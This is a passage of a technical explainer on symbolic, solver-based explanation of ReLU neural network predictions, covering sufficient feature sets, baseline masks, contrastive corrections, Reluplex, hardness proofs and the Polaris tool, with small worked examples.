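# Using SMT solvers to find the minimal input regions behind a neural network's prediction

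## What does it mean for part of an input to be critical to a prediction?

A neural network classifier is a long arithmetic formula. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the figures on a loan application, and computes a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Anyone with the network's weights can repeat the calculation, but its thousands or millions of multiplications reveal little about which parts of the input mattered. Many explanation methods therefore give each feature (each pixel, word or figure) an importance score. A smaller family, the symbolic methods, treats the network as a set of mathematical constraints and uses a solver to answer exact questions, such as whether the prediction would stay the same if only certain pixels were kept, what the smallest such set of pixels is, and how far the input is from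 the nearest one with a different prediction.

Unlike an importance score, a symbolic answer can come with a proof. But the proof covers only the question as it was formally stated, and people mean several different things by a "critical" part of an input. Those meanings give different answers even on a network with three inputs.

### Linear steps and switches

Most of the networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant to get a total z, and outputs max(0, z). The neuron acts as an on-off switch, passing on a positive total unchanged and otherwise outputting zero (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). A layer of these neurons turns a vector v into ReLU(Wv + b), where W holds the weights and b the constants, and a network stacks these layers.

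If every switch stays in a fixed position, only the linear steps remain, and the output is a linear function of the input. A different pattern of switches gives a different linear function, so the network as a whole is piecewise linear, made of flat pieces joined at creases. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ switch patterns.

A tiny network is enough to show what follows. It has three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

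- h1 = max(0, 2x1 − 2x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2 + x3 − 1)
- score = h1 + h2 − 0.5

A positive score means class A. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1). For this input, h1 is 0, h2 is 1 and the score is 0.5, so the network predicts A. All of the positive contribution comes from h2.

### What a solver answers

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is a program that decides whether any choice of values makes a logical formula true. The formula may combine "and", "or" and "not" with statements from some branch of mathematics. For ReLU networks, this is usually linear real arithmetic, in which every basic statement is a linear inequality such as x1 + 3x2 ≤ 10. The formula can describe how a ReLU neuron switches on and off because "or" can join the two cases: either the neuron's total input is positive and its output equals that total, or the total is not positive and the output is zero.

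Solvers handle "or" by working through cases. The survey article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* illustrates the standard loop with a small formula requiring that a < 3 and that either a ≥ 3 or a ≥ 5. The solver first treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and looks for truth values that satisfy the logic. It finds a candidate in which "a ≥ 3" is false and "a ≥ 5" is true. A second component, which handles arithmetic, then checks whether any number fits this candidate and finds none. The solver adds a constraint that rules out this combination and searches again. No candidates remain, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

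*SMT Solver Outputs*, part of the documentation for the widely used solver cvc5, describes three possible answers. "Satisfiable" comes with values that make the formula true. "Unsatisfiable" means that no values do. "Unknown" means that the solver could not decide, either because its procedure is incomplete for that kind of problem or because it reached a limit on time or another resource. An "unknown" answer is not evidence for either of the others. A "satisfiable" answer is easy to check by running the network on the returned values. An "unsatisfiable" answer is a claim about every allowed input, usually infinitely many, so sampling cannot prove it.

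In the example, suppose we ask the solver for an input with x1 = 1 and a score of zero or less. The formula is satisfiable because x2 = 1 and x3 = 0 give a score of −0.5. If we instead fix x2 = x3 = 1 and leave x1 free, the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves that x1 cannot change the prediction on its own.

Linear programming and mixed-integer programming solvers are older tools that do related work. A linear programming solver takes a list of linear inequalities and finds a point that satisfies all of them and makes some linear quantity as small or as large as possible. It cannot express "or", so it can handle a ReLU network only one switch pattern at a time. Mixed-integer programming can express "or" because it lets some variables be restricted to whole numbers. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) gives an exact model of this kind, with one 0-or-1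 variable per hidden neuron to record whether its switch is on. The model needs finite lower and upper limits on each neuron's total beforehand, and its strength depends heavily on the constants that users derive from those limits, according to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023).

For ReLU networks, the choice between SMT and mixed-integer programming is mostly practical. Albarghouthi treats the two problems as equivalent when the formula is in linear real arithmetic, and says mixed-integer solvers may sometimes be faster. But SMT supports a wider range of formulas, including ones that describe the bit-level arithmetic of a real computer or the text-processing code that feeds a network.

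### Two things called a region

The word "region" has two meanings in this work, and they are easy to run together because both refer to the input.

*Scaling Symbolic Methods Using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation* (Sahoo, Venugopalan et al., 2020) treats a region as a subset of the features of one particular input. It represents the region as a mask, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the image, where 1 keeps a pixel and 0 sets it to zero. The region can be drawn on the image to show where the evidence for the prediction lies.

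*Interpreting Neural Network Judgments via Minimal, Stable, and Symbolic Corrections* (Zhang, Solar-Lezama and Singh, 2018) uses a different kind of region, a set of points in the space of all possible inputs, where each point is a complete input. In one example, a network judges mortgage applications. For a rejected applicant, the paper plots a triangle on axes of interest rate and debt-to-income ratio. Each point in the triangle is a complete application that the network would accept, with the applicant's other details unchanged, so the region is not part of the original application.

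In the three-input network, {x1} is a region in the first sense, a set of feature names. The points within the input limits that satisfy the linear inequalities x1 ≤ x2 and x2 + x3 ≤ 1.5 form a region in the second sense. At all of these points, h1 is zero and h2 is at most 0.5, so the network assigns none of them to class A.

The two senses are connected because fixing some features at their values and letting the others vary gives a set of points. For example, fixing x2 = x3 = 1 and varying x1 gives a line segment. Claiming that certain features determine the prediction means claiming that the prediction is the same at every point in such a set.

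### Which features suffice when the rest are blank?

The first of three questions is whether the network's prediction stays the same when the discarded features are replaced with a fixed, supposedly uninformative value, called the baseline. If X is the image, M is the mask and M ⊙ X is the masked image, the task is to minimize the sum of M's entries while the network still gives M ⊙ X the same class as X. Sahoo and colleagues attribute this formulation to earlier work and start from it, but they solve a different problem.

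A baseline is necessary because a network needs a number for every input feature, and a feature can't be deleted without retraining. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls zero the canonical choice, reasonable but arbitrary, and notes that any baseline is ambiguous because the blank value is also a legitimate input value. In an image of a handwritten digit where black is 0, replacing a black pixel with the baseline changes nothing. A smallest zero-baseline mask can therefore never contain a black pixel, even if the network depends on that pixel being dark, as it might when distinguishing a 0 from an 8.

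The table applies the question to all eight masks of the example. Its last column belongs to the next question.

| Features kept at 1 | Score with the rest at 0 | Lowest score with the rest anywhere in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| x1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| x2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| x3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| x1, x2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| x1, x3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| x2, x3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

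The smallest mask that preserves class A keeps only x1, with a score of 1.5. On the original input, x1 contributes nothing because x2 cancels it and h1 is 0. Blanking x2 removes the cancellation and turns h1 on, so the masked input reaches class A through a neuron that was inactive on the original input. Although the mask is a correct answer to the question as posed, it explains little about how (1, 1, 1) got its label.

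A related problem with real networks is that a photograph with most of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in their training data. Sahoo and colleagues warn that explanations based on the prediction for such an input are unreliable.

The smallest mask also depends on the baseline. Suppose the baseline value of x2 is 1 instead of 0, while those of x1 and x3 stay at 0. Keeping x1 then gives the input (1, 1, 0) and a score of −0.5, while keeping x3 gives (0, 1, 1) and a score of 0.5. The smallest mask is now {x3}, although the network and the input are unchanged. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) stress this dependence in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, but they also note that a baseline sometimes has a natural meaning. For instance, some language models learn during training to treat a special mask token as a missing word.

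### Which features suffice whatever the rest are?

Under a stricter definition, which uses no baseline, a set of features S is a sufficient region if holding S at its actual values keeps the prediction the same for every allowed setting of the other features. In symbols, f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for all allowed z, where f gives the predicted class, x is the original input and the features outside S take their values from z. Much of the literature calls such a set a sufficient reason or an abductive explanation.

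Keeping only x1 = 1 fails this test, because x2 = 1 and x3 = 0 bring the score down to −0.5. The pair {x2, x3} passes, because fixing both at 1 makes h2 equal to 1 and the score at least 0.5. The pair {x1, x3} also passes, because the score is then 1.5 − x2, which is at least 0.5. The pair {x1, x2} fails, because the score is then x3 − 0.5, which is negative when x3 = 0. So x3 belongs to every sufficient region, even though it is absent from the smallest zero-baseline mask.

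"Every allowed setting" also needs a definition. It may mean the whole range of each feature, as it does here, or only a neighbourhood of the original input, where each freed feature may move by at most a chosen amount, the perturbation radius epsilon. A sufficiency result is close to meaningless without its radius, because a small radius makes sufficiency easy to achieve. If no feature in the example may move by more than 0.2, then x2 + x3 − 1 stays at or above 0.6, and the score stays positive even when no feature is held fixed. The empty set is then a sufficient region, which shows that the prediction is stable within that radius but not which feature matters.

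Over full ranges, by contrast, the regions can grow so large that they stop being informative. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) describes the usual response, which is to require only that the prediction survive with some stated probability when the other features are random. If x2 and x3 are independent and uniform on [0, 1], holding x1 = 1 preserves class A with probability 29/32, about 91 percent. By that standard x1 looks like a good explanation again. But holding x2 as well lowers the probability to 50 percent, so fixing more of the true input can make the prediction less likely to survive. Under the strict definition, holding another feature cannot weaken an explanation, because it only shrinks the set of inputs to check.

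### Which changes flip the prediction?

The third question, conversely, is whether changing a few features while holding the rest fixed can alter the class. A set of features S is a contrastive reason if some allowed new values for the features in S produce a different prediction when all other features stay the same. In the example, {x3} is a contrastive reason because lowering x3 to 0.5 or below brings the score to zero or less. Changing x1 or x2 alone never changes the class, but setting both to zero does.

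A set of features is sufficient exactly when the features outside it do not form a contrastive reason. The set {x1, x2} is not sufficient because it leaves x3 free, and changing x3 alone can flip the class. One solver query can therefore test both whether a set is sufficient and whether the remaining features form a contrastive reason. The query checks the formula "these features keep their values and the class changes." If the formula is satisfiable, the solver has found a flip, and if it is unsatisfiable, the solver has proved that the held features are sufficient.

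A contrastive reason lists only the features to change. Zhang and colleagues also ask how far to change them and in which direction, for decisions with one preferred outcome, such as a loan approval. They define a correction as a vector of changes that moves the input to the preferred class, and a symbolic correction as a connected set of corrections described by linear constraints. If "not A" is the preferred outcome, the nearest correction to (1, 1, 1) lowers x3 by 0.5. The resulting point is one of many in the region given earlier by x1 ≤ x2 and x2 + x3 ≤ 1.5. A loan applicant would fairly clearly find a correction useful, but it is less clear that a doctor looking at a scan wants to know the nearest scan with another diagnosis. A sufficient region may serve the doctor better.

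### Minimal and minimum

The full set of features is always sufficient, as *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) observes, so we must also require the set to be small. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient, and minimum if no sufficient set has fewer features. Bassan and colleagues call these subset-minimal and cardinally minimal. Every minimum set is minimal, but a minimal set can be larger than the minimum.

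Among the zero-baseline masks, {x2, x3} is minimal because the network no longer predicts class A if either feature is removed. It is not minimum, because {x1} is smaller. A search that starts with all three features and discards x1 first would stop at {x2, x3}, which is the more sensible explanation in this case. A minimal or minimum answer need not be unique. Both sufficient pairs in the example are minimum, and a solver that returns one of them does not indicate that the other exists.

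A valid baseline mask can become invalid when features are added. Keeping x1 preserves class A, for example, but keeping both x1 and x2 does not. In a larger network, removing any single feature might make a mask invalid even though removing several at once would leave a much smaller valid mask. Bassan and colleagues' definition rules this out by requiring that no smaller subset of any size be valid. For sufficient regions, checking single removals gives the same result as checking every smaller subset, because adding features never breaks sufficiency.

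The minimum set is hard to compute under every definition, but harder under some than others. For ReLU networks, Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that finding a minimum set with a fixed baseline is NP-complete, which means there is no known fast general method. They place the same problem for sufficiency over a neighbourhood in a class that most theorists believe is harder still. Checking one baseline mask takes a single run of the network, while checking one candidate sufficient region requires a proof about infinitely many inputs.

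Papers do not always use these terms this way. The "minimal" masks of Sahoo and colleagues are minimum in the sense above, since their solver minimises the number of kept entries. Zhang and colleagues judge whether a correction is minimal by its distance from the original input, not by the number of features it changes, so a small change to three features can count as smaller than a large change to one.

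## How does a solver search for the smallest region, and why does it stall on a small network?

To find the smallest mask that preserves a prediction, a solver needs a description of the network in which the mask is the unknown. The direct approach is a full encoding, which describes every layer with constraints. Sahoo and colleagues tried this with an SMT solver on a small classifier of handwritten digits, but the solver failed on most of the images they tested. The network had only 32 hidden neurons, so its size alone doesn't obviously explain the failure.

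### Writing the network as constraints

The encoding starts with one variable Mᵢ per feature and the constraint "Mᵢ = 0 or Mᵢ = 1". With a baseline of zero, the masked input has the value MᵢXᵢ in position i. This expression is linear because the image is given, which makes Xᵢ a constant.

Each hidden neuron in the first layer then adds a linear equation for its total:

zⱼ = Σᵢ WⱼᵢXᵢMᵢ + bⱼ

and a two-case constraint for its switch:

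(zⱼ > 0 and hⱼ = zⱼ) or (zⱼ ≤ 0 and hⱼ = 0)

In a deeper network, the outputs hⱼ feed the equations of the next layer in the same way. The last layer has one linear equation for each class's score. The prediction stays the same only if the original class scores higher than every other class, which adds one inequality for each of the other classes. Finally, the solver must make ΣMᵢ as small as possible.

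For the three-input network at (1, 1, 1), the full encoding is short:

- M1, M2 and M3 are each 0 or 1
- z1 = 2M1 − 2M2 and z2 = M2 + M3 − 1
- h1 = max(0, z1) and h2 = max(0, z2), each written as two cases
- h1 + h2 − 0.5 > 0
- minimise M1 + M2 + M3

Two neurons have four switch patterns, each of which leaves only linear conditions on the mask.

| h1 | h2 | Conditions on the mask | Smallest mask |
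|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −0.5 > 0 | impossible |
| on | off | M1 − M2 > 0.25 and M2 + M3 ≤ 1 | x1 |
| off | on | M1 ≤ M2 and M2 + M3 > 1.5 | x2, x3 |
| on | on | M1 > M2 and M2 + M3 > 1 | impossible |

The best of the four is {x1}, which matches the result of checking all eight masks by hand. The last row is impossible only because mask entries must be 0 or 1. If fractions were allowed, M = (1, 0.5, 1) would turn both neurons on and give a score of 1. The second row would also have a "smaller" solution, M1 = 0.3 with the others at zero, which keeps only 30% of one feature. A solver therefore has to work through cases for the mask entries as well as for the neurons.

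### Splitting cases and repairing values

Once the solver has picked a case for every "or", it has a plain list of linear equations and inequalities, which it can pass to the simplex method. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes simplex as a process of repair. The method gives every variable a current value and a lower and upper limit. The values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their limits. Simplex picks one of these variables and brings it back within its limits by changing another variable in the same equation. That may push a third variable outside its limits, which simplex then repairs. If every variable ends up within its limits, the case has a solution. If a variable is outside its limits and no other variable in its equation can move to bring it back, the case is impossible.

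Each run of simplex is usually quick, but with n ReLU neurons, the solver may have to split the problem into 2ⁿ linear problems and run simplex on each. Katz and colleagues observe that this tends to happen in practice, so the plain encoding works only for very small networks.

Their own solver, Reluplex, delays splitting. It treats "ReLU" as a basic constraint alongside linear inequalities and gives each neuron two variables, one for its total and one for its output. During the search, the output may temporarily differ from the ReLU of the total, just as simplex allows a variable to be temporarily outside its limits. Reluplex then repairs the pair by changing one of the two values. It splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after repairing that neuron five times, a threshold the team chose by experiment.

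In the paper's worked example, a network with two hidden neurons has an output that always equals its input, and the question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at zero. It raises the output to 0.5, then raises the first neuron's output to match. That neuron's total is still zero, which is inconsistent with its new output, so Reluplex raises the total to 0.5 as well. Finally, it raises the input to 0.5 and adjusts the second neuron's total. All constraints now hold, and the solver has not split on either neuron.

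Reluplex also uses known limits to settle neurons without splitting. In the three-input network, for example, if the solver tries M2 = 1, then z1 = 2M1 − 2 can't be positive, so h1 must be off and there is no second case to explore. On larger networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons settled all the others. When a contradiction appears, Reluplex works out which earlier split caused it and goes directly back to that split.

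Reluplex was tested on prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The first test used eight simple queries, all satisfiable, and allowed each solver four hours per query. Of the four general SMT solvers tested, CVC4 and Z3 answered none, and Yices and MathSat answered two each. Gurobi, a linear and mixed-integer solver, answered three. It was quick when it could avoid splitting and otherwise ran out of time. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds.

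Proving that something never happens took Reluplex much longer. For one safety property, it completed proofs on 41 networks in about 110 hours total and timed out on four more. General SMT solvers usually calculate with exact fractions, whereas Reluplex uses floating-point numbers for speed. It monitors the rounding error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

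These results don't carry over directly to masks. A query about the aircraft networks has five continuous inputs, whereas a mask for a digit image has 784 entries that must each be 0 or 1. Reluplex also checks only whether a solution exists and doesn't search for the smallest one.

### Asking for the smallest mask

Sahoo and colleagues used Z3 because it can minimise a quantity subject to constraints. They name the optimising version of the solver but don't explain how it minimises. The simplest method needs only yes-or-no answers. The solver finds any valid mask, counts its entries, adds the constraint that the next mask must have fewer, and searches again. When the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the last mask found is a minimum.

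In the example, the solver might first return all three features. If we then ask for at most two, it might return {x2, x3}, and if we ask for at most one, it returns {x1}. It then has to rule out the empty mask, which fails with a score of −0.5. Removing features one at a time can get stuck at {x2, x3}, as we saw earlier, but this search can't, because each query covers every mask up to the size limit, not just subsets of the last mask found.

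A solver could find the minimum for 784 pixels in at most ten queries by halving the range of possible sizes each time, but the individual queries are hard, especially those close to the minimum. To confirm that a 40-pixel mask is the smallest, for instance, the solver must rule out every mask of 39 pixels or fewer. If it stops before then, it may have found a valid mask, but it hasn't proved that the mask is the smallest.

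### The test on handwritten digits

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a 28 × 28-pixel image. Sahoo and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs and ten outputs, one per digit. They drew 100 images at random from the validation set and used Z3 to search for the smallest zero-baseline mask for each.

The paper gives two different counts of the solver's successes. In the body, the solver returned "satisfiable" for 41 images and "unknown" for the other 59. In the appendix, it solved 34 with a limit of 60 minutes per image. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The run with the higher count may have had a longer time limit, but the paper doesn't give that limit.

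The appendix breaks down the 34 successes by digit. The solver succeeded on 8 of the 14 images of a 1 and 8 of the 14 images of a 4, but on only 2 of the 15 images of a 7. It solved none of the 8 images of a 0 and none of the 11 images of a 3. The average running time was 35.59 minutes, which matches the figures for the individual digits only if it covers just the solved images. The average over all 100 images was therefore higher, at nearly 52 minutes if the other 66 runs all used their full hour.

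Every image that the network classifies correctly has a valid mask, because keeping every pixel gives back the original image. An "unknown" answer therefore means that the solver could not both find the smallest valid mask and prove that it was the smallest.

Checking a mask takes only about 25,000 multiplications on this network. The search is the slow part, because there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible masks, or about 10²³⁶. Masking a black pixel changes nothing under a zero baseline, which shrinks the problem, but a digit drawn with 150 non-black pixels still has about 10⁴⁵ masks. The 32 neurons have only about 4.3 billion switch patterns, so the number of pixels may have been more of an obstacle in this experiment than the number of neurons.

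### Is nonlinear arithmetic to blame?

Sahoo and colleagues offer a different explanation. They describe the full encoding as a problem in nonlinear real arithmetic, where unknowns can be multiplied together, and note that the decision procedure for that theory takes doubly exponential time. For a problem of size n, an exponential procedure might need 2ⁿ steps, and a doubly exponential one 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

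For this network, though, the problem doesn't have to be nonlinear. The masked pixels are linear in the mask because the image is fixed, and each ReLU can be split into linear cases. The only curved part is the sigmoid at each output, which maps a score to the range from 0 to 1. A sigmoid always rises as its input rises, so applying it to all ten scores can't change which is the largest. The solver can therefore leave out the sigmoid and compare the scores that go into it. Many classifiers use the softmax function instead, which also preserves the order. The text around Sahoo and colleagues' formula describes the quantities to compare as logits, the usual name for scores before this last step.

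They also acknowledge that linear arithmetic would not make the problem easy. Even for ReLU networks, the solver has to combine simplex with a search through logical cases, and both can take exponential time in the worst case. This seems to explain the difficulty better than the remark about nonlinear arithmetic.

It is less clear how much of the failure came from the set-up. The appendix describes the encoding as nonlinear, and Sahoo and colleagues report no comparison with a linear version. They also tried only Z3 on the full encoding, and it was one of two solvers that answered nothing in Katz and colleagues' comparison three years earlier. A mixed-integer solver with a linear encoding might well have handled more than 41 of the images. The experiment is good evidence that Z3 struggled with this encoding, but it doesn't establish on its own that a 32-neuron network is too large for solvers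 to handle.

### The proof that verification is hard

There is also a theoretical reason to expect any solver to struggle. Katz and colleagues set out to prove that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide, given a network and linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, whether any input that meets the input constraints produces an output that meets the output constraints. NP-complete problems have no known fast method. The proof relies on two other properties of these problems, that their solutions are easy to check and that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all.

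The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true-or-false values that make every clause true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and replaces "not c" with 1 − c. For a clause with the terms q1, q2 and q3, it calculates

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

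Each clause's y value is 1 if at least one of its three terms is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The last layer adds up the y values, so for n clauses, an output of n means that every clause is true. A fast way to decide whether the network can output n would therefore also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

The argument works when every input is exactly 0 or 1, but a network's inputs can be fractions. If all three terms are ⅓, then y is 1 although none of them is true. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such values by adding, for each input x, the calculation

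max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

where ε is a tiny positive number, and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. But at x = 0.5 both terms are zero, which is within the permitted range. The check lets through the values that it was supposed to catch.

Sälzer and Lange identified problems with this step and repaired it in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). They note that a later paper by Katz's team had also fixed it. One check that works requires max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) to equal ½, which is true only when x is 0 or 1.

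Sälzer and Lange found another gap in the half of the proof meant to show that solutions are easy to check. Katz and colleagues had argued that one could guess an input and run the network on it. This works only if some valid input is short enough to write down, which they did not show. Sälzer and Lange guess the switch pattern instead. With the pattern fixed, a linear program finds the input, and standard results on linear programming guarantee a solution of reasonable length.

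So the theorem still holds, and Sälzer and Lange extend it. They show that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and separately for networks whose weights and constants take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero). But they also show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because a solver can then try every switch pattern and solve a linear program for each.

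That exception is of limited help for masks, because mask entries must be whole numbers. The MNIST network's 32 ReLUs have about 4.3 billion on/off patterns, which is a large but not astronomical number. However, each pattern leaves an integer program to solve instead of a linear program, and integer programs are NP-hard in general, even with no neurons left to split.

Settling for a nearly smallest mask doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Bassan and colleagues, who proved that finding the smallest baseline mask is NP-complete, also show in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that it is NP-hard to guarantee a mask within a factor of n^(1−δ) of the smallest, for n features and any δ above zero. Keeping all n features is always within a factor of n, so no fast method can guarantee a much better result on every network unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions. As they point out, this doesn't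 directly show how long heuristic methods take on real networks. A trained digit classifier may be much easier than the worst case, and Z3 did solve a third or more of the images.

### Are there networks for which the search is easy?

Finding the smallest mask would be simple if the score were a single linear formula with two possible classes. Each kept pixel would add a fixed amount to the score, so one could add pixels in order of contribution, largest first, until the class was right. This fails in a ReLU network because a pixel's contribution depends on which other pixels are present, as when x2 cancels x1 in the three-input network.

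In *The Minimal Feature Removal Problem in Neural Networks*, El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2022) look for conditions under which a similar greedy method would still work. They study the smallest set of features that changes the prediction when replaced with baseline values. They prove that finding this set is intractable for general fully connected ReLU networks, but claim a fast method for monotonic ones. A network is monotonic if raising any input never lowers the score, which is guaranteed if none of its weights is negative.

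Their claim was originally broader. El Harzli's *Minimal Explanations for Neural Network Predictions* (2022), an earlier version of the work, claimed that the greedy method needed only "mild assumptions" about the activation functions, the rules such as ReLU that turn a neuron's total into its output. Six months later they had restricted the claim to monotonic networks, and the published version is titled *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023).

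Monotonicity makes it much easier to test whether some features are sufficient for a positive prediction whatever values the others take. The worst case is always when every other feature is at its lowest value, so one run of the network is enough to check. If the lowest value is also the baseline, any valid baseline mask is a sufficient region.

El Harzli and colleagues show that finding the smallest such region remains intractable for monotonic networks whose neurons jump abruptly from one output value to another. For continuous activation functions, they propose a method that starts with every feature at its lowest value, restores each one separately to its true value, and records the resulting score. It then restores the features cumulatively, from highest score to lowest, until the original prediction returns. This takes about two runs of the network per feature, and they claim that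 the result is always a smallest sufficient set.

A small example casts doubt on that claim. Take four inputs between 0 and 1, all equal to 1, and a network that predicts the positive class when

max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.3x3 + 0.3x4 > 0.7

This is monotonic. Restoring x1 or x2 alone gives a score of 0, while restoring x3 or x4 alone gives 0.3. The greedy method therefore starts with x3 and x4, reaches 0.6, and has to add both x1 and x2 before the prediction returns. It keeps all four features, although restoring only x1 and x2 gives a score of 1, which is enough.

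The weak point in the proof seems to be a lemma that describes each feature's influence as a single constant multiplied by an amount common to all features. This is correct for one neuron, but with several neurons a feature can have a different weight in each, and the proof still uses one constant for all of them. The greedy method's answers remain sufficient, because the network gives the same prediction even in the worst case. But they may not be the smallest, and as the example shows, they may include features that could be dropped.

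On a loan dataset with 28 features, El Harzli and colleagues took about 1.5 seconds to find each set of features that changes the prediction, and these sets contained 1.8 features on average. The sufficient sets took 5 seconds and contained 27.6 features on average. The researchers attribute this size to the strict definition of a sufficient set. That may be right, but some of these sets could also be larger than necessary.

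Restricting networks to be monotonic also lowers their accuracy. The loan model, trained with every negative weight reset to zero, was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for the best published model. The restriction suits images even less, because a bright pixel in the centre of a digit may be evidence for an 8 and against a 0.

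## How do Zhang et al. (2018) find the nearest set of inputs that changes the decision?

Polaris, the tool that Zhang and colleagues built, produces answers on networks with up to 4,096 hidden neurons, while Z3 performed poorly on a network with 32. The two results are not directly comparable, because Polaris uses Gurobi to solve linear programs instead of using an SMT solver, and it returns corrections instead of masks. Polaris starts from one changed input that already gets the wanted decision and works outwards one switch pattern at a time. It does not search all the patterns, so it cannot prove that its answer is the nearest one.

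### Minimal, stable and symbolic

A correction is useful only if it is small, so Zhang and colleagues measure its size, by default as the sum of the absolute changes to all features (the L1 norm). Corrections close to it should also work. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that a debt-to-income ratio 10% lower would have secured the loan, and the applicant returns with one 11% lower. The applicant would reasonably expect approval, but a neural network might still reject the application. Zhang and colleagues therefore call a correction e-stable if every correction within distance e of it also leads to the preferred class. The number e is the stability radius.

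A symbolic correction Δ, being a whole set of corrections, also shows the applicant a range of acceptable values and how one depends on another. It is e-stable if it contains at least one "stable region center", a correction δ whose neighbours within distance e all lie in Δ too. Its distance from the original input is the size of its nearest stable centre:

dis_e(Δ) = min ‖δ‖ over all stable centres δ in Δ

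If there is no stable centre, the distance is infinite. The ideal answer is the stable symbolic correction with the smallest distance.

In the three-input network, with "not A" preferred as before, the nearest correction to (1, 1, 1) lowers x3 to 0.5. This correction isn't stable, because the class returns to A at x3 = 0.51. If only x3 may change and the stability radius is 0.05, the nearest stable range is 0.40 to 0.50, centred on x3 = 0.45.

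### From one correction to a linear region

Polaris limits how many features may change at once and runs a separate search for each combination of that size. In the example, one of these searches holds x1 at 1 and lets x2 and x3 vary between 0 and 1.

The search begins with a variant of the fast gradient sign method, which makes small input changes to fool a network. Polaris calculates how strongly each free feature affects the output, moves only the most influential one by a small step, and repeats until the class changes. In the example, raising x2 would lower the score, but x2 is already at its limit, so Polaris moves x3 instead. With steps of 0.2, x3 goes from 1 to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.4, where the score is −0.1. This overshoots the nearest correction by 0.1.

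Polaris then records which neurons are on at this point. The network is linear across inputs with the same on/off pattern, so a short list of inequalities describes every successful correction that shares the pattern. Each "on" neuron must have a total of at least zero, each "off" neuron must have a negative total, and the preferred class must have the higher score. Zhang and colleagues call the set of corrections that satisfy these inequalities a verified linear region.

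At (1, 1, 0.4), h2 is on. The total of h1 is exactly zero, which the inequalities count as on. The region is therefore:

- 2 − 2x2 ≥ 0
- x2 + x3 − 1 ≥ 0
- x3 < x2 − 0.5

With x2 on the horizontal axis and x3 on the vertical, this is a triangle with corners (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25).

### Crossing into the next region

Other patterns may also contain successful corrections, and Polaris finds them by testing the edges of the regions it already has. For each neuron, it uses the linear programming solver to look for a point where that neuron's total is exactly zero, every other neuron keeps its position, and the network still predicts the preferred class. If one exists, Polaris flips the neuron and adds the region on the other side.

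The test for h2 is whether some point satisfies x2 + x3 = 1 and x3 < x2 − 0.5. The point (0.9, 0.1) does, with a score of −0.3. Turning h2 off gives a second triangle, with corners (0.75, 0), (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.25). The test for h1 also succeeds, along the edge x2 = 1, but crossing that edge would require x2 > 1, so it adds no new region. Together, the two triangles form a four-sided shape.

The test works because a ReLU network is continuous. When a neuron's total is zero, its output is zero whether we treat it as on or off, so the linear formulas for the two patterns agree along their shared edge. If the preferred class wins at a point on that edge, it also wins a short distance to either side, so the successful corrections in the two regions touch. If the neuron's output jumped at zero, the score could change abruptly at the edge, and a success there would not guarantee success on the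 other side.

The edge test uses just one linear program to check whether the edge between two patterns contains any accepted inputs. The test is needed even when the patterns differ by only one neuron, because the edge between them might contain only rejected inputs. Checking directly whether two regions intersect can take a lot of computation when many features vary.

Zhang and colleagues say the method also applies to continuous activation functions that piecewise linear functions can approximate. The proof then covers only the approximation, and extending it to the original network would require a bound on the approximation error.

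Polaris repeats the test from each new region until it finds no more regions or reaches a chosen maximum, m.

### Fitting a simple shape

The combined regions can have a jagged outline that would be hard for a loan applicant to interpret. Polaris therefore looks for a large, simple shape inside them, either a box or a simplex (a triangle when two features vary). To find a simplex, it starts with a random one inside a random region and moves each corner slightly in a random direction, as long as the shape grows and stays inside the regions. It stops when it can't enlarge the shape further. For a box, it moves the sides instead.

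Because Polaris selects large boxes, it can miss the nearest answer. The largest box in the example, with x2 between 0.75 and 1 and x3 between 0 and 0.25, is easy to understand but further away than necessary. With a stability radius of 0.05 in each direction, the nearest stable centre in this box is (0.95, 0.20), at a distance of 0.85 from the original input. A much smaller box around (0.95, 0.35) would also be stable, at a distance of 0.70.

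After searching every combination of features, Polaris returns the symbolic correction with the smallest distance.

### Sound, but not optimal or complete

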